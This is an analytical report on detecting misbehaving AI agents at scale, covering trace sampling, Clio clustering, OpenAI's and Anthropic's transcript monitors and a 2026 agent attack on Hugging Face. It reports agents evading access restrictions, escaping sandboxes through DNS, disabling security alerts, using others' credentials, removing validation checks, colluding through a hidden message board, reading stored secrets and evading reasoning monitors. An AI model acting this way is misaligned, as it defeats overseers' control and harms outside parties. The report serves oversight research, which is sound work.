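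The stored traces are also a biased sample of the pool. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs have errors, and the software keeps all of those and a random 1% of the other 9,800. Errors then appear in 200 of 298 stored traces, or 67%, although the true rate is 2%. An analyst can correct for this by counting each randomly kept trace 100 times, if the software recorded why it kept each one.

Some systems check every session automatically before anyone samples it. The engineers in CNCF's article use software to flag completed traces with loops, tool errors or high cost, and people review only the flagged sessions. They also set an alert for any session that costs several times the agent's recent average. If cost rises in proportion to tool calls, run 9 costs about 2.9 times as much as the others, so an alert at twice the average would catch it but one at three times would not. Neither alert would catch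 an agent that copies a secret file in a single cheap step.

Their software sends traces in batches from memory, so a failure of the tracing service never stops the agents, but it may lose the spans from the time of the failure. They therefore also recommend an append-only log of every tool call. The software removes passwords and personal data from each entry before storing it.

### How Clio summarizes conversations

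Counters can't show what people and agents were doing unless someone chose the categories beforehand. Anthropic's Clio uses language models to find categories in the conversations themselves. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the following steps:

1. Take a sample of conversations. Some studies sample Claude's answers and keep the conversation around each one, which favours long conversations. Others sample conversations directly.
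2. Extract "facets" from each conversation, such as its language, its number of turns or a one-sentence summary of the user's request. The model has instructions to omit private information.
3. Convert each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group similar summaries with k-means, a standard clustering method.
4. Discard clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
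5. Have a model write a title and a short description of each remaining cluster, again without private information.
6. Have another model check the descriptions and remove any cluster that still reveals private information.
7. Arrange the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

The whole process cost an estimated $49 per 100,000 short conversations. To test its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 broad topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about subjects such as drug manufacturing and extremism, it got 84% right. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and poorer test data. Both tests measure how well Clio reconstructs large categories, so they give little evidence of how well it can find a rare case.

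Reviewers also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. In run 9, an accurate summary of the request could still omit the probing, because the user asked only for the original task. To detect the probing, an analyst would need a facet about the agent's conduct, such as whether it did anything outside its task.

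Such questions need careful wording. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if the model is asked for a problem in every conversation, it will always find one, however minor, and recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable". The model that describes the clusters also tends to overstate safety problems, partly because its instructions encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly.

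### How a lone case disappears

Clio deliberately removes lone cases by setting a minimum cluster size, because a cluster with one member could identify a person. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

Most lone cases probably disappear before the minimum applies. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, even an outlier, so run 9 would most likely join a large cluster with a title such as "debug software". The model that writes the description is given only a sample of the cluster's summaries, which may not include the one from run 9. Even if it does, the model is instructed to describe what the members have in common, so it would probably leave out what makes run 9 different.

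Even a fairly large group of runs can fall below Clio's minimum cluster size. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of this minimum. Suppose a study samples 26% of a day's runs (250,000 of 960,000), and 100 of the day's runs misbehaved in the same way. About 26 of them will be in the sample, and Clio will discard their cluster even if it groups them perfectly. About 190 runs would have to misbehave for an even chance of reaching 50 in the sample.

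Readers can sometimes work out the size of an omitted category by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. The published figures omit the "high" category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group. An investigator can learn from the figures that one unusual conversation exists, but can't identify it.

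### Finding coordinated misuse

Anthropic's safety staff use Clio with several of the privacy protections turned off.

| | Research on usage | Safety investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Automated removal of clusters with private information | Yes | No |
| Link from results to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who can see the results | Analysts, and sometimes the public | A small number of authorized staff |
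| Business customers' traffic | Excluded | Some traffic from Anthropic's own programming interface |
| Accounts with zero-retention agreements | Excluded | Certain accounts excluded |

Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises that Clio never analyses a specific person's behaviour, but the promise covers only the uses that the page describes.

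In one investigation, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff examined the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt to generate sexual role-play. A third cluster led to accounts reselling access to Claude. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it caught several attempts at misuse that a search for matching text would have missed because their wording varied.

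Anthropic has also used Clio to look for problems that nobody had anticipated. It ran Clio after the October 2024 launch of a Claude model that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. It compared Clio's clusters with the output of its safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In one cluster of role-play with sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations.

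In all these cases the cluster was a lead, and staff had to look at individual accounts or conversations to confirm it. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically based on a cluster. If it had deleted the underlying conversations, it would have known that something odd was happening but had little basis for acting against anyone.

### Disputes over Clio's privacy protections

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy protections on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. But if clusters averaged 100 conversations, as the paper's cost estimate assumes, there were only about 50 descriptions to check. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%.

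Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outside researchers use its results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The groups saw only categories and percentages, so they couldn't check whether Claude had classified a conversation correctly. Anthropic first had them test their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

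A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published clusters and failed, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially, which would also hide larger groups of misbehaving instances.

Annamalai and colleagues tested a different threat, in which an attacker adds conversations to the data that Clio analyses. They ran a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, with almost no false answers. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the dataset was large, and the automated privacy check missed major leaks.

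Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was taking place or what it was about, and the added conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They argue that the Imperial College audit did not cover this threat.

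Random sampling also protects the target, because an attack can't reveal a conversation that isn't in the study. If a study samples only 1% of conversations, the risk to one person from that study looks small, though it would grow with repeated studies. But the experiment shows that a minimum cluster size offers little protection when an attacker can supply the other members of the cluster.

### What a formal privacy guarantee would hide

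Annamalai and colleagues favour systems with formal guarantees and name URANIA as one. The standard guarantee is differential privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues considered difficult to apply to Clio's detailed text descriptions. In its simplest form, it requires that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the operator chooses. The same rule limits how well anyone can detect a single bad run from the published results:

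chance of an alarm with the bad run ≤ e^ε × chance of an alarm without it.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate has at most a 2.7% chance of detecting one bad run, however the results are analyzed. This limit is the false-alarm rate multiplied by e^ε, or by e^(kε) for k bad runs. With five bad runs, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer rules out detection, so a summary with this guarantee could still reveal a coordinated group. But if the guarantee protects all of a user's records together, it also hides a single user with a thousand bad runs.

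### What operators have to keep

The EU AI Act sets minimum logging rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and some regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and organizations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

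The general rule refers to events and doesn't mention an identifier for each instance. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must show when each use began and ended and which input led to a match. For other systems, the log must make the system as traceable as its purpose requires. A log that mixed the events of thousands of runs might not meet that standard, but the Act leaves this unclear. Most pools of coding agents would fall outside the high-risk category.

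Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If transcripts average 200 kilobytes, 960,000 a day take up 192 gigabytes, or about 35 terabytes over six months. Collecting them in usable form is harder. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, describes agent identifiers that are not yet standardized and logs scattered across many machines. Communication delays also make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same moment. The report collects expert opinion and does not measure how many operators keep a record of each run.

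Under a zero-retention agreement, the AI company generally doesn't store the customer's prompts and answers after handling a request. It can still check them as they pass through and may keep billing totals, but it can't search old transcripts for a problem it discovers later. The customer may be the only one with a full record. Rao and colleagues also note that promises to business customers may prevent a company from sharing information, and that activity logs may contain personal data that it can't legally share without consent.

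### Privacy and traceability

The best argument for keeping full records is that nobody knows in advance which run will matter. Anthropic searched old transcripts to find the four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, and daily averages from the same period would not have revealed them. A misbehaving agent may also harm outsiders who never agreed to the operator's privacy terms and who depend on the operator's records to find out what happened.

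The argument for deletion is that almost all the stored records belong to people who did nothing wrong. If 10% of transcripts contain private information, as in Tamkin and colleagues' sample, and one run in 100,000 is bad, the operator stores 10,000 private transcripts for every bad one. An employee could misuse them, an outsider could steal them, and a government could demand them. Deletion removes these risks, which would remain if the operator kept the transcripts and promised to look only at suspicious cases.

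One compromise is to delete transcripts after a few weeks unless a monitor has flagged them. This protects most users, but it also deletes every bad run the monitor missed, which a later investigation would need most. Another is to leave the records with the customer, as in the Anthropic service for businesses described earlier. That works when the customer wants to find the problem, but it would not have worked against the accounts reselling Claude, because those customers were breaking the rules.

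The balance also depends on whose instances are in the pool. A company's own research agents mostly handle its own code and data, so a full record of each run exposes relatively few outsiders. These agents may also have unusually broad access to the company's systems. The case for keeping every transcript is therefore much stronger for them than for a chatbot that people consult about their health.

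## How AI companies screen individual agent runs

OpenAI and Anthropic store transcripts of their own agents' work and use AI models to read them. The models pass the most worrying cases to people. Because each run gets its own verdict, a bad run doesn't become harder to find as the pool grows. The chance of catching it is roughly

coverage × sampling rate × recall,

where recall is the share of bad runs that the reviewing model recognizes. With 99.9% coverage, a review of every covered run and 70% recall, the chance is about 70%. If the reviewer reads only a random 0.2% of runs, it falls to about 1 in 700.

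According to a comparison of the three companies by Diario TI (2026), Google DeepMind's June 2026 plan for controlling its agents uses similar measures: coverage, ability to detect misbehaviour, and response time. Response time matters because a correct verdict can't stop a run that has already ended.

### OpenAI's monitor in March 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents. A model called GPT-5.4 Thinking read the whole transcript of each session, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. It assigned each session a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end, and suspicious cases went to human reviewers.

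IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor read tens of millions of transcripts in five months, covering more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI intended for rare, serious cases such as a model scheming coherently.

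In one case, an agent that received the error "Access is denied" tried to get around the restriction by disguising suspicious content and splitting its work into steps that looked harmless individually. It then switched to a permitted method. An error counter would have recorded one ordinary error. After the run was flagged, OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour, and it rewrote them for many other runs. This made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

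There was one moderate alert for every 20,000 transcripts if "tens of millions" means 20 million, or one for every 80,000 if it means 80 million. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke misbehaviour, so genuine cases were even rarer.

The 1,000 alerts average about seven a day, roughly the same rate as the 50 or so transcripts a week that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring sends to a person. This may be a coincidence, since the pools and severity scales differ. But both numbers depend on where the company sets its threshold, and a company with more reviewers could set a lower one, so the number of alerts is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave.

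### What zero highest-level alerts can show

A monitor that reads every transcript has no sampling error, but it can still miss serious cases. As with sampling, if the misses are independent, the chance of missing all k serious cases is (1 − r)ᵏ, where r is the monitor's recall. The table shows the largest k for which there is still at least a 5% chance of no alerts.

| Recall | Serious cases that could remain undetected |
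|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Even 298 cases in 20 million transcripts would be only one in 67,000. If the monitor's misses were independent, zero alerts would be strong evidence that serious cases are rare, even if the monitor were poor. But the misses are probably correlated, because the agents are copies of a few models. A model that can hide one kind of scheming from the monitor can probably hide it in every run, in which case recall for that kind of scheming is close to zero and reading more transcripts doesn't help.

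OpenAI said in March that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic, but that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. If employees reported m incidents and the monitor caught them all, the lower 95% confidence limit on its recall is 0.05^(1/m), or 74% for ten reports and 90% for 30. The limit applies only to the kinds of incident that employees notice, which are probably the easiest to detect. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

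OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a later post, acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to observe. It describes auditor agents that change a model's tasks and surroundings to provoke such failures. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked their progress. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards detect these known cases. If a monitor catches 90 out of 100 cases of one kind of failure, its recall for that kind is about 90%, but its recall for failures that no auditor has provoked is unknown.

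### Four layers in October 2026

OpenAI expanded the system after the July attack on Hugging Face. Diario TI and NDTV Profit describe four automated layers. In the table, "no further review" doesn't mean that OpenAI deletes the transcript.

| Layer | What it examines | What it passes on | What gets no further review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Everything flagged, plus a random 5% of the rest | The other 95% of unflagged activity |
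| 1. Model reviewer | The recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had | Suspicious activity | Activity that looks acceptable |
| 2. Investigating agent | The agent's full history, plus the results of any code the investigator runs | Cases that still look serious | Cases with an innocent explanation |
| 3. Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs and other system records | Alerts to people | Cases that don't justify an alert |

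Activation probes are small classifiers that look for patterns in the numbers a model computes while producing text. They need little computing power, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer, as do frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which the newest models learn from rewards for completing tasks. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

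OpenAI uses two types of investigating agent. Security investigators look for incidents that may need someone to intervene, such as an agent escaping its sandbox (the isolated environment it works in). Alignment investigators look for behaviour that researchers should study. The network logs in the last layer are useful because they don't depend on the agent's own account. An agent may write that it is reading a local file while the logs show a connection to an outside server.

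Each layer can also lose a bad run. Suppose the probes, the reviewer and the investigating agent each recognize 90% of bad runs, independently. The random 5% raises the share that gets past the probes to 90.5%, so

0.905 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 73%

of bad runs get through all three. For traffic that skips the probes, the figure is 81%. In return for these losses, each extra layer removes false alarms that would otherwise take up people's time.

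### Why a random 5% goes to the reviewer

If the reviewer saw only flagged runs, OpenAI could calculate how many flags were false but not how many bad runs the probes had missed. According to Diario TI, OpenAI sends the reviewer the random 5% because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

Suppose the probes examine a million transcripts and flag 20,000, and the later layers confirm 80 of these as bad. A random 5% of the other 980,000 is 49,000 transcripts, and the later layers find three bad runs among them. Each stands for about 20 unflagged runs, so the probes missed an estimated 60. Their recall is then

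80 / (80 + 60) ≈ 57%.

Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 missed runs to 175, which corresponds to recall between 31% and 87%. Even if the sample had contained no bad runs, the upper bound under the rule of three would be about 60 misses.

The random sample also takes up most of the reviewer's time in this example. The reviewer reads 69,000 transcripts, 49,000 of them only because they were randomly selected. OpenAI could sample a smaller share of runs, but the estimate of missed runs would become less certain.

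The estimate includes only bad runs that the later layers recognize. If they recognize half of the bad runs in the random sample, the probes missed about 120 runs instead of 60. The sample also can't measure the reviewer's mistakes on traffic that never passes through the probes. To measure those, someone has to check transcripts that the reviewer cleared. The evaluation methods OpenAI lists for the system include audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

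### A training run that reached the internet

In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. It exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened their isolation.

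An agent would take about 13 actions in those 18 minutes at the rate estimated earlier for Anthropic's agents, one action every 80 seconds. That is enough to send data outside the company, but a responder can still stop the run and inspect its workspace. A monitor that starts only after the session ends, as in March, would have raised the alert later.

A chart of all DNS queries across a large training cluster would probably have missed this run. A count of outside connections from isolated environments could have caught it. That count should be zero, so a single connection is enough to trigger an alarm, however large the pool is. But the software has to count the right events, and engineers may not be monitoring a route they believe is closed.

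OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access. It describes cutting off the entire cluster, which should make any outside connection easier to recognize as a fault.

### Anthropic's 0.2% sample

Anthropic published a risk report on August 14, 2026, covering the period to July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low".

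Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviewed transcripts of internal use after the fact, using models weaker than the ones they monitored. Anthropic said that most high-risk internal use took place on monitored surfaces (the tools and systems through which staff run its models) but gave no percentage. It reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some traffic. That traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models had entered outside organizations' systems. The blog rud.is (2026) also places all of these incidents on the surface sampled at 0.2%.

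The breaches became public in July 2026. Anthropic's search of 481 million stored transcripts found four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet. Diario TI's comparison doesn't explain what first alerted the company.

A 0.2% sample was unlikely to reveal the breaches if they involved only a few runs. With one bad run in each of the four evaluations, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 0.8%. With 50 bad runs in each, the chance is 33%.

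The location of the incidents doesn't prove that light monitoring caused them, because cybersecurity evaluations ask models to attack computer systems and are therefore more likely than office work to end in a breach. But that risk also means they need a higher sampling rate. If 10,000 of a million transcripts come from such evaluations, sampling everything at 0.2% means reading 2,000 transcripts, while sampling 10% of the evaluations and 0.1% of the rest means reading 1,990. The second plan makes a bad evaluation run 50 times as likely to be sampled, but halves the chance for a bad run elsewhere.

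Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes broader changes. The company extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and restarted its internal cybersecurity evaluations with new safeguards. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier for them. The monitor described earlier, which in August blocked actions before they were executed, also provides protection that doesn't depend on finding a bad run in a sample.

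### Runs that no monitor reads

Outside testers found coverage gaps in both companies' systems. At OpenAI, about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults.

If bad runs are spread evenly, a gap of this size has a limited effect. When monitoring catches 70% of the bad runs it covers, a fall in coverage from 99.9% to 90% lowers the chance of catching a bad run from 70% to 63%. But bad runs may be concentrated in the gap. In March, the unmonitored traffic at OpenAI came mainly from custom or local setups. If misbehaviour were 100 times as common there, the unmonitored 0.1% of traffic would contain 9% of the bad runs.

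Several known incidents began in runs that the companies' monitoring did not cover. The July attack started in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. rud.is describes an agent at Anthropic that deleted computing jobs while working for an employee whose AI use the company didn't log.

OpenAI has responded by extending its monitoring. By October, it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model at the time. By November, it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

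A monitor can also fail after an operator has turned it on. A user told one of OpenAI's agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. An operator can look for such failures by sending regular test alerts and checking that they arrive. The operator can also compare the number of runs launched with the number reviewed to detect missing reviews, and use run identifiers to find which runs were missed.

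### Reviewers that share the agents' weaknesses

In March, an OpenAI model was reviewing the work of other OpenAI models. If models from one family tended to deceive their developer, the reviewer might choose not to report an agent. Even an honest reviewer may share an agent's mistakes. An agent that wrongly concludes a rule doesn't apply to its task may persuade a reviewer with similar training.

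A developer can add older models or another company's models as reviewers. The benefit depends on how often the reviewers miss the same bad runs. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad runs independently, together they miss 1%, but this rises to 5% if the second misses half of the runs that the first missed. Weaker models, such as the ones Anthropic used, may also be easier to fool. OpenAI's activation probes and network logs provide different kinds of evidence, so they may reveal bad runs that every text reviewer misses.

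Access to an agent's reasoning can make a reviewer less accurate. Diario TI cites an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model that METR examined. A monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning but only about 1% when it could. A plausible explanation is that the model had written a convincing justification. In other cases, the reasoning is the clearest evidence that an agent intends to break a rule, so hiding it from every reviewer would be risky. A company could use one reviewer that sees the reasoning and another that doesn't, but it would have to handle false alarms from both.

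### Waiting for a person

At the time of OpenAI's October report, alerts outside frontier training reached responders only during working hours, and responders received no alerts for internal Codex traffic. An agent that triggered an alert at 6 p.m. on Friday could continue for 63 hours before someone returned at 9 a.m. on Monday. METR found that human review at Anthropic lagged by days.

One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026, and the company discovered it on September 28, 72 days later. By then, stopping the agent could not undo the report.

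False alarms are a practical reason to limit night-time alerts. Google DeepMind used a prototype monitor to review about a million coding-agent tasks and found that most flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeager agents. Engineers woken for each one would soon ignore the alerts. OpenAI's decision to reserve round-the-clock alerts for frontier training is reasonable because staff know least about how models still in training behave, although Codex agents can also do damage at night.

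Automatic blocking, which Anthropic already uses, reduces the need for a quick human response because a person can review the decision later. But mistaken blocks interrupt legitimate work, so the company still has to decide how strong the evidence must be to trigger a block.

### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before their release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* in December. In it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) define an agent as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. They tracked properties that make this possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had warned in *Loss of Oversight* in May that such a decline was likely without effective intervention. That report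 drew on 25 expert interviews, and the December report adds results from the institute's own tests.

In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger Zvi, who quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters. He concedes that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some sabotage and escape attempts.

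Developers try not to train models to evade monitors. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags its reasoning may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Anthropic therefore doesn't train its models against the monitor that looks for cheating in its training data. It also modified its new classifier for reinforcement learning environments to avoid rewarding evasion.

Alert counts would also become misleading if agents became harder to monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad runs and raises 200 correct alerts in a month, which implies 250 bad runs. The next model version is harder to monitor, so the monitor catches only 40% of bad runs and raises 120 correct alerts in a month. Alerts have fallen by 40%, but bad runs have risen from 250 to 300.

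OpenAI tracks the number of misalignment flags during reinforcement learning and uses it to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The count can reveal a change across the pool that looks too minor to report in any single transcript. But the count can also fall because the monitor misses more cases, so OpenAI needs to know whether the monitor's recall has changed. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Repeating the same planted tests on each model version would show whether the monitor still catches the cases it caught before.

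## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test of pool-level alarms

OpenAI was not running its transcript monitors on the tests involved when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its staff depended on alarms about networks, servers and accounts that thousands of agents shared. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), both long reports from August, describe what happened. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the second report.

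### A test with tens of thousands of agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a specified flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string of characters. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. But the agents could install software through the package manager Artifactory, and they all used the same copy of it.

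Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, and many ran for several days. About 1,200 found a message board that one agent had improvised inside Artifactory. By July 13, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

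If the pool had 30,000 agents, about 4% of them used the board and 2.3% joined the attack, which is a very large group compared with those in the earlier examples. A monitor that flags 0.5% of ordinary agents would flag about 150 of the 30,000, with a standard deviation of 12. Flagging the roughly 700 attackers as well would put the count 57 standard deviations above normal. Even if the monitor flagged only one attacker in ten, the count would easily have crossed a three-sigma limit. Dilution therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the attack. The company had no monitor scoring these agents individually, so it had no count of flagged agents to plot.

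### The signals from May to July

In May, two months before the attack, agents in training started leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, and by May 26 some had used Artifactory to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw one agent using the shared notes in late May and also noticed forbidden internet access. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew about the internet access more than six weeks before the breach.

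The later signals came from automated alarms and from Hugging Face itself.

| Date | Signal | What it could identify | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for open connections across a network | The test behind the traffic, once staff investigated | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 4 and 5 | Artifactory failed under heavy use, and monitoring raised an alert | The shared server, and then an unauthorized user account on it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, revoked credentials and resumed tests on July 7 |
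| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | The victim, but not the attacker | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual identity-related calls | Accounts belonging to Artifactory | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Credentials in the agents' stored files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | The link between the two companies' incidents | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

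In the June 27 investigation, responders traced the port sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The technical report does not explain the advice to let the test continue. One plausible reason is that the activity looked like an untidy version of the assigned work, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers.

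Eight days later, another investigation found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although the June responders had found one. Rebuilding the server erased the board as a side effect. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, about three hours after the earliest run in Wijk and colleagues' data began.

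OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face detected it first. In an announcement quoted by the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions and said the case matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been predicting.

The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own research systems, which agents had turned to, rather than Hugging Face. Between the alert at 12:03 and the first attempts to stop the tests at 17:37, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of the machines that Artifactory ran on. Comparing records revealed the link to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

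June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends. OpenAI doesn't cite this as a cause, but weekend staff may have had fewer specialists to consult about an unfamiliar alert.

### Alarms about shared systems

Each automated alarm concerned something many agents used, such as a network, a server or a service account. Like the count of outside connections described earlier, these alarms can respond to a single event, because a port sweep or a new administrator account should be very rare in a research environment.

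Pool-level alarms are much worse at identifying the agents responsible. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential, so its use didn't point to any particular agent. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the July outage, but the next message board required no login. Its entries carried only names that the agents had chosen, and some agents impersonated others.

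An alarm about a server also encourages engineers to repair the server. In early July, they replaced it, revoked its credentials and blocked the route that agents had used to gain control. Those steps would have been enough for an ordinary intruder or a software fault, but the behaviour came from a model, and new copies of it found another route within days. The rebuild had erased the messages but not what the model had learned. The technical report notes that these agents had trained during the weeks when the earlier board and internet access existed.

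### A flat rate of unauthorized communication

After the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to search the recorded reasoning and actions from one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

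Suppose that early in training, 100 of every 10,000 runs involve unauthorized communication, and one of the 100 is serious. Later, the total is still 100, but ten are serious. A control chart of the total would show no change, while a separate chart of serious cases would show a rise from one to ten. If the average were still one, a count of ten or more would occur by chance about once in nine million samples.

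An operator could also give each case a weight. With one point for a minor case and ten for a serious one, the score in this example rises from 109 to 190, an increase of nearly six standard deviations. Both methods require a monitor that can classify what the agents wrote by its content, because a simple message counter treats a question about a missing file the same as a stolen password. The operator also has to decide beforehand what counts as serious, whereas OpenAI could judge this after the incident.

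The overall rate of probing would have been a better pool-level metric. The same review found that agents probed parts of their surroundings that their tasks didn't involve, and that the overall rate of this probing rose. A chart would probably have shown the rise if OpenAI had been computing the rate at the time. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, argues that the models' probing and communication both became more frequent during training and were "not that hidden". For communication, OpenAI's data support this only for the serious cases.

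Average reward, the usual measure of progress in training, could have given the opposite impression. Some agents received a reward after using forbidden methods to complete a task, so their cheating would have raised the average.

### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

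(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

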